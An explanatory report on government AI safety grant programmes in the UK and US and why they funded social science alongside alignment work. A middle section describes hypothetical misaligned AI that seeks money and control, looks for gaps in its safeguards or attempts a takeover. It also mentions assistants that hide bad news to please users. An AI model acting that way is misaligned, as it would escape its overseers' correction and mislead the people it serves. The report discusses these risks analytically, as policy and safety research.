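# Social science in government AI safety grants: why funders included it and what it did for alignment

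## How government calls for AI safety research work

Since 2023, public funders in the United Kingdom and the United States have paid economists, sociologists, lawyers and humanities scholars, as well as computer scientists, to work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Their grants range from $75,000 or less for a workshop to £31 million for a national consortium. Some projects aim to change AI models, while others study the hospitals, courts and police forces that use them. This report covers why the funders included these disciplines and whether including them helped alignment, the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

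Three public bodies run the main programmes. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the UK's largest public research funder. Its seven research councils, which include the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), each award grants in their own group of disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government unit that tests advanced AI models and funds outside researchers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent federal agency that provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions.

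The UK government narrowed AISI's brief when it renamed the institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it announced that AISI would concentrate on dangers such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. AISI opened one of its two large grant programmes before the announcement and the other after it.

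### Alignment, AI safety, responsible AI and sociotechnical research

Funders use these four terms loosely, and an example helps separate them. Suppose a hospital gives its patients a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the chatbot says it is. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and the patient ends up back in hospital. The model gave a false answer, the patient relied on it without asking a pharmacist, and nobody at the hospital was checking what the chatbot told people.

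Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute describes the goal as AI that does what people mean it to do, causes no harmful side effects and stays where people can supervise and correct it. The institute warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on later ones. If a chatbot falsely reassured a user that two drugs were safe to take together, an alignment researcher would want to know why. The model may never have learned that the drugs interact, in which case better medical data might fix the problem. Or it may have learned this and given the reassuring answer anyway, because its training had rewarded answers that users liked. That would be an alignment failure, and a more worrying one, since the same habit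 could be much harder to catch in a more capable system.

AI safety is wider. Its aim, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), is to protect society from present and future harms arising from AI, so it covers the false answer, the patient's over-reliance and the missing check. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, divides the field in two. Model safety tries to make the models themselves safer, for example by testing them for harmful capabilities. Retraining the chatbot would fall under this heading. Systemic AI safety tries to protect the institutions and infrastructure where people use AI, and would include a rule that a pharmacist must review the chatbot's answers.

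Responsible AI is the funders' term for developing and using AI in a way that takes account of ethical, legal and social effects from the start. If a hospital were considering a chatbot to advise patients, a researcher in this tradition would ideally ask, before the purchase, whether anyone had tested it on patients whose first language was not English, what happened to patients' data, and who would pay if the advice was wrong. The term is loosely defined. In *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the call that led to the Responsible AI UK consortium, UKRI made defining "responsible and trustworthy" one of the winning team's early tasks. The call listed safety alongside fairness, privacy and transparency. UKRI also wanted the public to accept AI more readily and businesses to adopt it faster. An AI safety researcher need not share those aims, and might well advise a hospital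 to stop using its chatbot.

Sociotechnical research is an approach that can serve any of these aims. It studies a technology together with the people and organisations that use it. A sociotechnical study of the hospital would follow the false answer from the model to the patient to the ward. It might find, say, that patients double-check less as the chatbot becomes more accurate, so that removing half of the model's errors removes less than half of the harm. Funders had a similar case in mind. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), a guide for applicants to AISI's systemic grants, includes a sample problem statement about reliance on medical and legal chatbots. The statement criticises earlier research for concentrating on benchmarks of what models can do, while data on how people use them was lacking.

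### Where a call steers research

A call is a funder's published invitation to apply for money. The funder sets the budget and the size of awards, and also steers research through the scope, the rules on who may apply, the choice of reviewers, and the final selection.

The scope of a call is its statement of what the money is for, and small changes in its wording can change who is able to apply. A funder with £2 million to spend on medical chatbots might set the scope as "methods that reduce false statements in chatbots' answers". Machine-learning researchers and computational linguists would apply, perhaps with a doctor on the team to mark the answers. If the scope were instead "methods that reduce harm to patients from false statements in chatbots' answers", the same teams could still apply, but so could a psychologist who wants to test whether a warning makes patients ask a pharmacist,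 a health-services researcher with a plan for spot checks, and a lawyer who suspects that hospitals would check more if they were liable. The machine-learning teams would then have to share the same £2 million with these applicants or compete with them for it.

*Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the guide for the systemic grants, uses AI-generated misinformation to illustrate the scope. Projects could look for ways to build users' trust in legitimate content, even where AI output is unreliable, but training a model to produce more factual output was out of scope. The funders also asked for work on the next two to five years and were less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might be much further off. Teams that wanted to change how models behave, or to prepare for systems far more advanced than those of 2024, therefore had little reason to apply.

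The AI Security Institute (AISI) set a different scope for its later fund, the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets two priority questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Neither question names a discipline, and an economist who studies incentives could try to answer both, though the health-services researcher with the spot checks would struggle to do so.

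Eligibility rules mostly concern organisations and countries. NSF's programme, called Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT), was open to US universities, companies, non-profits, tribal nations and some state and local agencies, as NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024) sets out. The Alignment Project took applications from universities, non-profits and companies around the world. But a funder can also write rules about disciplines, and the UK's councils have done so in quite different ways:

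- For a set of AI research hubs, UKRI addressed its invitation to science and engineering disciplines, from computer science to chemistry.
- For a programme that AHRC ran on responsible AI, UKRI ruled out teams from a single discipline and expected at least three disciplines in the leadership.
- In UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, the consortium listed thirteen fields from applied ethics to sociology and refused to fund any application without technical and non-technical disciplines working on joint activities.
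- For a fellowship scheme in 2025, EPSRC excluded people with a background in core AI research altogether, according to the University of Cambridge's *EPSRC Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*.

AISI did not require teams in either of its programmes to include a social scientist or a lawyer. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* invited systemic proposals from researchers in every field and at every career stage, and the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, the official listing for AISI's later fund, says progress "won't come from one discipline alone". Such a requirement guarantees a mix of disciplines on every team, though some teams may recruit a social scientist or a lawyer only to satisfy the rule. An open invitation avoids forced partnerships, but researchers who have never thought of their work as AI safety may not realise that it includes them.

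Reviewers also influence which projects get funded, because people from different disciplines disagree about what counts as good work. A panel of machine-learning researchers may mark down a year-long interview study in hospitals for lacking a benchmark, and a panel of sociologists may mark down a new training method for ignoring the hospitals where it would be used. At NSF, a programme officer usually picks three to ten outside experts in the fields a proposal covers. They score it on its potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. For ReDDDoT, they also had to judge whether the team's make-up and its plans to involve the people affected suited the project's goals. UKRI chose the leaders of Responsible AI UK without written outside reviews. An interdisciplinary panel read the applications, and a panel then interviewed the teams. A primary criterion was "fit" to the call, which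 included engagement across technical, sociotechnical and humanities disciplines.

In the Alignment Project, AISI also influenced proposals before review. Each shortlisted applicant spent about four weeks refining their plan with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed it. This helps economists and psychologists who are new to alignment, but it also lets the funder steer unfamiliar ideas towards questions it already recognises.

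Reviewers' scores do not always settle the final selection. EPSRC and the business agency Innovate UK ran the review of the systemic grants, using reviewers from outside UKRI and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the organisers reserved the right to choose the shortlist partly at random. AISI told applicants that it would make the final decision. Responsible AI UK aimed to fund at least one keystone project on each of its three themes, so a proposal on an unpopular theme could be funded ahead of one with a better score. ReDDDoT's philanthropic partners helped fund the programme but took no part in the merit review, whereas in the Alignment Project each member of the coalition of funders, which includes AI companies, may score applications by its own criteria.

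### The four main programmes

Responsible AI UK both receives and distributes public money. The University of Southampton's *UK to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023) announced the award to a consortium it leads, which has since passed much of the money on. The consortium has funded three large keystone projects, one on law enforcement, one on the limits of language models in medicine and law, and one on audits by non-specialists, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. It also makes much smaller awards, such as the close to £200,000 shared by 11 projects in Responsible AI UK's *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants* (2026). In the United States, NSF divided its ReDDDoT money among planning grants, workshops and larger three-year projects.

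The AI Security Institute's (AISI) systemic grants are small and exploratory, at up to £200,000 each. The fund began with £4 million, and the government planned to raise it to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI selected twenty projects. Alignment Project grants are worth up to £1 million and support work in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science.

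| Programme | Year | Budget | Awards | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK | 2023 | £31m, plus £4m that UKRI added for keystone and related projects | One consortium, which makes further grants | Create a UK and international "ecosystem" for responsible and trustworthy AI | UKRI; UK government's *54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* |
| ReDDDoT | 2024 | More than $18m | 44 | Build ethical, legal, community and societal considerations into the life cycle of technology | NSF |
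| Systemic AI safety grants | 2024 | £4m at first, with £8.5m planned | 20 | Increase society's resilience to AI-related risks | Computer Weekly; AI Security Institute |
| The Alignment Project | 2025 | £27m | 60 | Accelerate progress in alignment research | AI Security Institute |

The budgets are less comparable than they look. A notice of the Responsible AI UK call from the University of Cambridge (2022) gives a total budget of £31.2 million and a maximum grant of £25 million, on the usual UK terms, with the funder paying 80% of a project's full cost. The £31 million headline figure is therefore probably the full cost of the work, with UKRI initially contributing closer to £25 million. ReDDDoT's total covers biotechnology and disaster prevention as well as AI. Universities hold several of its 44 awards jointly, and merging those with the same title leaves 37 projects.

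The Alignment Project is only partly government-funded. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, and other companies and foundations also contributed. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and about one in thirteen won a grant. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the awards, it expected to open another round the following summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

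Only one of the four programmes in the table has alignment in its stated aim. Counting alignment results is therefore a poor test of the other three, and especially unfair to the systemic grants, whose funders excluded work on the models themselves. Those three programmes could still have helped alignment indirectly, through a method or finding that alignment researchers used. They could also have harmed it by drawing away money or people that would otherwise have gone to alignment, or by broadening "safety" so much that funders overlooked alignment.

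## The argument that AI safety depends on where a system is used

Before it opened its systemic grants, the UK institute had mostly studied how people could misuse AI models and how the models could cause harm by accident. It then gave a reason for looking further. The risks, according to the AI Safety Institute, also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. The case for spending safety money on social science builds on that claim:

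1. Whether an AI system harms anyone depends on the model, the people who use it and the institutions around them.
2. Tests of the model alone therefore miss some of the harm.
3. Social scientists have methods for studying what those tests miss.
4. So funders of AI safety should pay for those methods.

The guide for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, cites two works for this approach. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the principles engineers use to prevent accidents in aircraft and other automated systems. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing AI at three layers, of which the model is only one. The idea therefore has support inside a leading AI company as well as among its critics.

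### How accidents happen

System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with hazards. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if they miss each other. Engineers try to identify such states in advance and impose constraints that keep the system out of them. A constraint can be a line of code, a physical barrier, a rule for operators or an inspection by a regulator. Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that reliable components do not guarantee a safe system. People can die because of how the parts, the operators and their employers interact, even when each part does exactly what its designers specified.

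One of Dobbe's cases is a crash in Florida in May 2016. A Tesla running on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway, and the driver died. Tesla said that neither the software nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers should keep their hands on the wheel. The US crash investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe sees two possible remedies. One is to rebuild the vision system so that it detects the lorry. The other, which requires no improvement in the model, is to allow the system's use only where its mistakes cannot create a hazard.

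In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many of the families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe analyses the case with Leveson's "process model", which lists what anyone controlling a process needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and an understanding of how it behaves. The Dutch system used illegitimate data, lacked adequate safeguards, and was run without regard for what a false accusation would do to a family. A more accurate classifier would have led to fewer false accusations, but the people still wrongly accused would have needed a proper way to contest the decision.

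A sceptic can accept all this and still prefer to work on the model. Every accident has many causes, and institutions can be among them without being the best place to intervene. Correcting a chatbot's error about warfarin protects patients in every hospital at once, whereas new checks on the wards have to be introduced hospital by hospital. This is a strong reason to correct the model whenever someone knows how, but Dobbe replies that often nobody does. Training can make an unsafe output less likely but cannot rule it out, so designers should expect the model to fail and examine what happens when it does.

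Dobbe's cases only partly support that answer. He chose them to illustrate Leveson's lessons, so they cannot show how often changing institutions prevents harm better than changing models. They also involve systems with fairly narrow jobs. Listing every hazardous state is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which may both give medical advice and write software. Dobbe warns that the flexibility of AI makes his methods difficult to apply.

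### What tests of the model miss

In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and US share prices briefly fell. Weidinger and colleagues mention the episode in a longer case study of misinformation. It illustrates how their three layers differ.

The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data and outputs. Before the image appeared, an evaluator could have measured how realistic the generator's pictures were. Automated scores do this by comparing generated images with real ones, though some match human judgments of quality poorly. For text, the TruthfulQA test measures how often a model gives false answers learned from imitating human writing. But whether an output misleads people depends on more than its accuracy and realism. Hardly anyone would believe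 a lifelike video of a cat scuba diving, for example.

At the *human interaction* layer, researchers study the people who use the system or see what it produces. They could show the Pentagon image to volunteers, vary the account that posted it, and ask who believed it. The answers would probably differ from person to person. Earlier experiments found that people believe misinformation more readily after seeing it repeatedly, and that they are better at spotting a deepfake video when the person in it matches their own demographic group. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that labelling some content as false can make unlabelled content seem more accurate. An engineer could therefore build a label that correctly identifies most fakes without discovering that it makes the rest more convincing.

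The third layer, *systemic impact*, concerns society, the economy and the natural environment. The Pentagon image moved share prices because newsrooms repeated it and traders reacted. A researcher at this layer might study how newsrooms verify pictures, or whether the public comes to distrust genuine photographs as fakes become common. Forecasts can give some warning, but Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can measure such effects until people are using the system widely. They cite as a model a 2023 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to an AI system. The researchers wanted to find out whether AI was shrinking a public source of human knowledge.

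The best argument for testing only the model is that a capability test can set an upper limit on harm. If an image generator cannot produce a convincing photograph, it will not fool any newsroom, however careless. The test covers every setting at once and costs much less than a study of journalists. For dangers such as weapons design, where a single success could be catastrophic, a government wants to establish that the limit is low.

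Once a model can produce convincing fakes, though, the potential for harm is high wherever it is used, and a capability test no longer distinguishes a careful newsroom from a careless one. Some harms also involve no bad individual output. If most companies write their job advertisements with the same model, each advertisement may be good while the whole set becomes oddly uniform, and a test that scores outputs one at a time would miss this. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", which seems right.

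They also collected evaluations of social and ethical risks up to October 2023 to see how much testing went beyond the model, and found that most were at the capability layer. The search covered only work that the team and its reviewers knew about, but it was good evidence of a gap when the UK institute designed its grants in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the situation at the end of 2026.

### Whether social scientists can fill the gap

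The methods for the two outer layers are mostly familiar. Psychologists run experiments on trust and persuasion, and user researchers watch how people use a product, which is often not how its designers intended. Economists compare places that adopted a technology at different times, and ethnographers may spend months in a single clinic.

These methods have serious weaknesses, many of which Weidinger and colleagues list themselves. A pilot study in one company can give a misleading picture of the whole economy. For instance, the first firm to use a chatbot may win customers from its rivals, then lose the advantage when they buy one too. Forecasts of which jobs AI can perform do not show whether workers will become more productive or lose their jobs. Timing is the most damaging problem. Studies done after a system's release often arrive too late to influence its design, and by then people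 may depend on it. Earlier studies can still change the design but have less evidence to draw on, a trade-off known as Collingridge's dilemma. Because developers release new models every few months, a two-year study of one chatbot may describe a product that no longer exists.

Researchers can answer this objection by studying things that change more slowly than the models. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators partly blamed Uber, which had supervised its drivers badly and had no adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. As Dobbe points out, researchers had long studied how people work with automated systems such as aircraft autopilots. Findings about human attention will probably outlast several generations of models,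 and a funder worried about delay could favour them over studies of a single product.

The Uber case also limits what the argument implies about who should do the work. Much of what researchers know about complacency comes from psychology and human-factors engineering, and system safety is an engineering discipline. The argument supports experiments, field studies and impact assessments, whoever carries them out. A funder who wants to add a historian or a moral philosopher to the team needs another reason, such as a disagreement over what should count as harm.

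### Who should pay

A gap in knowledge does not by itself justify public money, because someone else might fill it or the money might do more good elsewhere. Weidinger and colleagues suggest a division of labour that helps with the first worry. Developers have the main responsibility for testing capabilities. Companies that build products on the models are best placed to study users, because they hold the data. Governments and other outside bodies are often best placed to study effects on society, because they have public data and a duty to think long term.

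If that is right, the case for public funding is strongest at the systemic layer. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the AI Security Institute post that launched the grants, gives the example of cyber-attacks. A capability test can show that a model would help someone carry out an attack, while systemic research examines how vulnerable a country's infrastructure is to such attacks and how defenders could use AI to protect it. AI companies have little reason to inspect a water utility's computers. The case for publicly funded studies of users is a little weaker, though companies may be reluctant to publish evidence that their own products make people careless.

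The argument does not address the second worry. It gives a safety funder a reason to spend something on users and institutions, but does not show whether the next £1 million would do more good there or in a machine-learning laboratory.

### A system with the wrong goals

Alignment researchers have a more specific worry than the broad safety concerns discussed so far. They fear that a highly capable system could pursue goals its developers never intended. Such a system might be dangerous in a hospital, a bank or a laboratory. Money and control over technology are useful for almost any purpose, so a system with almost any goal could have a reason to acquire them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, largely assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. If the danger comes from the system's goals, studies of AI in wards and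 newsrooms don't seem to address it, and would be safety research but not alignment research.

Setting still makes some difference, because a misaligned system that can move money and run code without approval has more opportunities to do harm than one that needs a person to authorise every action. Dobbe's advice to expect failure and plan for it also fits the Alignment Project's first priority question, about containing systems that attempt dangerous actions. But the failures in his cases came from flawed designs and careless organisations. A capable system with the wrong goals might look for gaps in its safeguards, which a faulty camera never does. Developers also cannot learn how to give a model the right goals from research on a hospital, however thorough it is.

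### Whether aligned systems would be enough

A more ambitious reply is that people could lose control even if alignment research succeeds. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment" in *Position*, a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, think and take part, and that people lose influence as AI takes over these roles.

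Suppose a government raises most of its revenue from a few AI companies. It used to depend on taxes from nurses and teachers, and a strike or a wave of emigration would have hurt it. Now it can neglect them without losing much revenue. Elections continue, but AI systems draft the laws, advise the ministers and write most of what voters read. Each system does what its ministry or company wants, but the government becomes less responsive every year, and citizens have fewer ways to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another in this way until they become permanent.

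Repairing one model may not fix gradual loss of control, because no single rogue system causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)*, which maps how different AI disasters might unfold, places much of the remedy after models are built, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. Economists and political scientists could contribute a good deal to that work.

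Critics doubt that the process would go so far. One, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people who lost their wages could still own capital, which aligned AI could invest for them. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. Some people would do far better than others, so the more likely result is a small group of owners and officials with enormous power. The critic finds it hard to see how that group would also lose control, since its members would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That estimate comes from rough notes and isn't based on a model, but the critic reasonably asks for a concrete account of how the powerful would lose control.

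In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another sceptic doubts that the failure is plausible if developers can cheaply align each system with its designers' intentions. The sceptic argues that people do not want to lose control, so they would ask their AI systems how to avoid it. A different commenter counters with a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. For example, someone who would rather not hear bad news can have an assistant that never mentions any. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the danger would remain even if AI were aligned with its users and developers, and he knows of no good solution.

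Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. In the narrow sense, a system is aligned when it does what the people directing it intend, so a ministry's AI can be aligned while the ministry neglects the public. The same case is a failure of alignment almost by definition in the broader sense, which requires a system to serve humanity's considered interests. The critics still have a substantial point in the narrow sense, because people with obedient and truthful AI would have powerful means of defending themselves, although whether they would use those means in time depends on politics as much as on technology.

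Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance, Circa 2049* extends the original argument by arguing that because people are slower than AI, institutions delegate more to it, people lose the skills they no longer use, and resistance becomes harder. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses Sahoo's paper, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions are aligned enough with people for errors to be corrected. If that assumption is wrong, much of the reasoning that follows from it needs to be reexamined.

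In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) argues from a social science perspective that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe the feedback that would speed up the loss of control but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back, so he expects protest, regulation and perhaps violent conflict rather than a smooth decline. Such resistance would make gradual disempowerment less likely and increase the need for social scientists. But Jedlička concedes that an AI system might attempt a takeover whatever the public does, and that social upheavals are notoriously hard to foresee. Funders can therefore more reasonably expect better explanations, and perhaps better preparation, from this research than reliable forecasts.

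Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that assessing AI risk means looking at economic, cultural and political systems as well as technical alignment. This gives a fund with a broad AI safety remit good reason to pay for research on users and institutions, especially where companies have little incentive to do it. It does not follow that this research is alignment research, or that an alignment fund should pay for it. Understanding why a ministry neglects the public will not show how to make its AI do what the ministry intends. To justify social science within an alignment budget, a funder needs a different argument, such as that alignment methods themselves rely on human judgment, which psychologists know how to study.

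## The UK's systemic AI safety grants

The UK institute (AISI) did not need that argument for its systemic AI safety grants, because it never presented them as alignment funding. It wanted to extend its work beyond models to the hospitals, banks and public services that were starting to use them. But some of the twenty projects were close to alignment research, and one was arguably alignment research, though it was not labelled that way.

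### What counted as systemic

AISI ruled out training a model to be more factual but allowed work on users' trust in legitimate content. In effect, a project was systemic if it would reduce harm without changing the model. The UK government had given a similar example in its May 2024 announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Researchers could try to curb the spread of fake images by intervening on the platforms that carry them, but not on the models that generate them.

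Many kinds of work pass this test. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* suggests studying how insurers could price the risk of rare AI catastrophes, how judges could assess evidence that might be AI-generated, and how laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA. A project could examine a sector's vulnerabilities, collect missing data or try out a remedy.

The boundary is hardest to apply to AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. AISI expected agents to spread and to interact more often within the two to five years it was considering. It therefore invited research on collusion between agents and on how "situational awareness and self-modification" might change their interactions, which are familiar concerns in alignment research. How agents treat each other depends heavily on the models inside them, so a researcher who finds a problem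 may well conclude that the model needs to change.

### The reasons ministers and officials gave

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary who announced the programme, said that the government now had ways to evaluate models and should turn to making AI safe across society, which she thought would take a diverse pool of talent and disciplines. By the time the call opened in October, a Labour government had taken office and the emphasis had moved towards growth. Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, said in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* that his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI" and that public trust was central to it. The grants would help by making AI safe where people used it.

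AISI's own reasons had more to do with research. In its answers to applicants' questions, it said it wanted to collect ideas about the risks, build a field of researchers, and find groups it had underestimated or had "little awareness" of. It included social science because, it argued, researchers need to understand the human and social side of each sector, as well as the technology, to find out what might go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks adopt advanced AI.

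The ministers' reason for the grants can conflict with AISI's. A study that found a hospital chatbot dangerous would be valuable safety research, but it would probably lower public trust and slow adoption. Kyle would presumably answer that lasting trust depends on real safety. That is plausible over the long run, though people can trust an unsafe product for years. The government said it would assess applicants on the problems and risks their research addressed, and did not ask them to show that their work would increase trust in AI or speed its adoption.

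Any other motives have to be inferred. AISI planned to enter the field by drawing on outside experts, so it may have lacked social scientists of its own. Small grants also let it explore a subject cheaply before spending more. Kyle's remarks about trust are weak evidence that ministers wanted social scientists to make the public comfortable with AI, and several of the winning projects were designed to look for failures. Neither the ministers nor AISI argued that social science would help align models.

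### From 300 applications to 20 awards

Applications were open from 15 October to 26 November 2024. Meanwhile, UKRI recruited reviewers through an open survey aimed at universities, businesses and charities. UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024) asked each volunteer for about three hours' work in the week after the deadline.

The programme received more than 300 applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 external reviewers cut them to a shortlist of 82. If each reviewer worked for three hours, each application received about an hour and a half of review time on average, split among its reviewers. That is not much time to judge proposals that might combine computing with law or sociology, in a field where researchers had yet to agree on what good work looked like.

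An expert panel then assessed the shortlist on merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI made the final choice from the panel's recommendations and awarded 20 seed grants of up to £200,000, for work lasting about a year. About one in fifteen applicants succeeded, or one in four of those shortlisted.

AISI did not publish scores or rejected proposals with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers favoured technical projects, how closely AISI followed the panel's ranking, or whether the organisers used their right to draw part of the shortlist at random.

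### Who won and what they studied

AISI named the project leads and their organisations but not their disciplines. The table below sorts teams by their leads' main fields. "Technical" means computing, engineering or robotics, and "social" covers social science, law, the humanities and policy research. "Mixed" teams have leads from both groups. Two teams from outside universities, one at a clinical AI company and one led by the national workplace safety regulator, appear as "practitioner".

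A project's object of study is the main subject of its title and AISI's short description. It may be the behaviour of a model or agent, a workplace or institution, or infrastructure, which here includes devices, data and channels of public information.

| Object | Project | Lead organisations | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or agent | Safety of agents that operate computers | Oxford | Technical |
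| Model or agent | Agents in competitive and cooperative games | Edinburgh | Technical |
| Model or agent | Cooperation among agents in telecoms | Leeds | Technical |
| Model or agent | Cooperation in systems of agents | King's College London | Technical |
| Model or agent | Hard choices and the "parity model" | Oxford | Mixed |
| Model or agent | Models that work out where a photo was taken | Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | Mixed |
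| Workplace or institution | AI guide for investment strategies | Edinburgh | Technical |
| Workplace or institution | Safe use of AI in the public sector | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Mixed |
| Workplace or institution | Workforce skills for AI-controlled machinery | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Mixed |
| Workplace or institution | Resilience and accountability in AI | East Anglia, Sussex | Mixed |
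| Workplace or institution | AI agents in judicial decisions | Ulster | Mixed |
| Workplace or institution | Investigating AI safety incidents | Nottingham | Social |
| Workplace or institution | Workers' capacity to counter AI risks | Queen Mary University of London | Social |
| Workplace or institution | Oversight of language models in clinics | Newton's Tree | Practitioner |
| Workplace or institution | AI in high-hazard industries | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Practitioner |
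| Infrastructure | Confidential running of AI models | Imperial College London | Technical |
| Infrastructure | Synthetic data for self-driving vehicles | Coventry | Technical |
| Infrastructure | AI agents that check information | Oxford, McGill, Mila | Technical |
| Infrastructure | AI in wearable devices | Glasgow, Edinburgh | Mixed |
| Infrastructure | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | Social |

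By this count, ten of the twenty teams had a lead from the social group and eight were purely technical, so AISI got a broad mix of disciplines without requiring one. Some placements are uncertain, especially those of the investment guide and the accountability project, because it is hard to tell from their titles what the research involved. The mix would still be broad if one or two projects were moved.

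Six of the nine projects on workplaces and institutions had a social scientist, lawyer or policy researcher among their leads, compared with two of the six on models and agents. It is more surprising that six projects studied models or agents, because the programme was meant to fund research beyond them.

### Projects that test the definition

Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham fits the call easily. Macrae is a professor of organisational behaviour and psychology who had already argued, in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, that people who govern AI should learn from air crash investigators. With the grant, he set out to develop ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. If a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice, an investigator might ask who had approved the chatbot, whether staff had reported earlier errors, and whether other hospitals had heard about them. The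 findings might later lead a developer to retrain the model, but the project itself would improve how organisations learn.

Gina Neff's project team at Queen Mary works with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions, to design ways for workers to monitor AI risks, according to *Claudine Tinsman*, the Digital Environment Research Institute's profile of one of the team's researchers. A warehouse worker might notice that a scheduling system was giving people unsafe shifts long before the software's developer did. The workers are helping to design the research as well as supplying data for it. A computer scientist could build a reporting tool without them, but would probably know less about which risks they see and which they would be afraid to report.

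At Imperial College London, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi planned a framework for "compartmentalized, confidential, and certified" inference, which means running a trained model on new data. A hospital might want to use an outside company's model on patients' records without letting the company see them, while the company might want to keep the model secret. Confidential computing protects both by processing the data in a sealed-off part of the hardware. This is computer engineering with no obvious need for social science, but it still meets AISI's test for systemic work because it makes the system around the model safer without changing the model.

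Yali Du's project at King's College London is harder to classify as systemic safety or model safety. Du, a computer scientist, studies whether groups of AI agents cooperate. The problem is systemic because a group can do badly even when no single agent is faulty. But the obvious way to study it is to test models before release, and AISI's answers to applicants listed the evaluation of harmful capabilities under model safety. The project counts as systemic only if a system can consist entirely of AI models.

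The Oxford project led by Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law, fits the theme of systemic safety least well, because it aims to change how AI systems themselves make decisions. Chang argues that most AI systems are built on the assumption that one option must be better than another, worse, or equally good. In a hard choice, she says, none of these is true, and the options are "on a par". For example, a hiring committee comparing a brilliant researcher with an inspiring teacher might find that neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, one extra publication would make the researcher the better candidate. Often it would not, so the candidates are not equal either.

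A conventional system would score both candidates and recommend whoever came out slightly ahead. *The Parity Model*, a description of the project by Oxford's Faculty of Law, outlines a system that would instead flag the hard choice and hand it to the committee. The members would decide which values mattered most in this case, and their commitment to those values would shape both the appointment and the algorithm's later decisions. The team was also designing an app, based on language models, to guide people through hard choices in their own lives.

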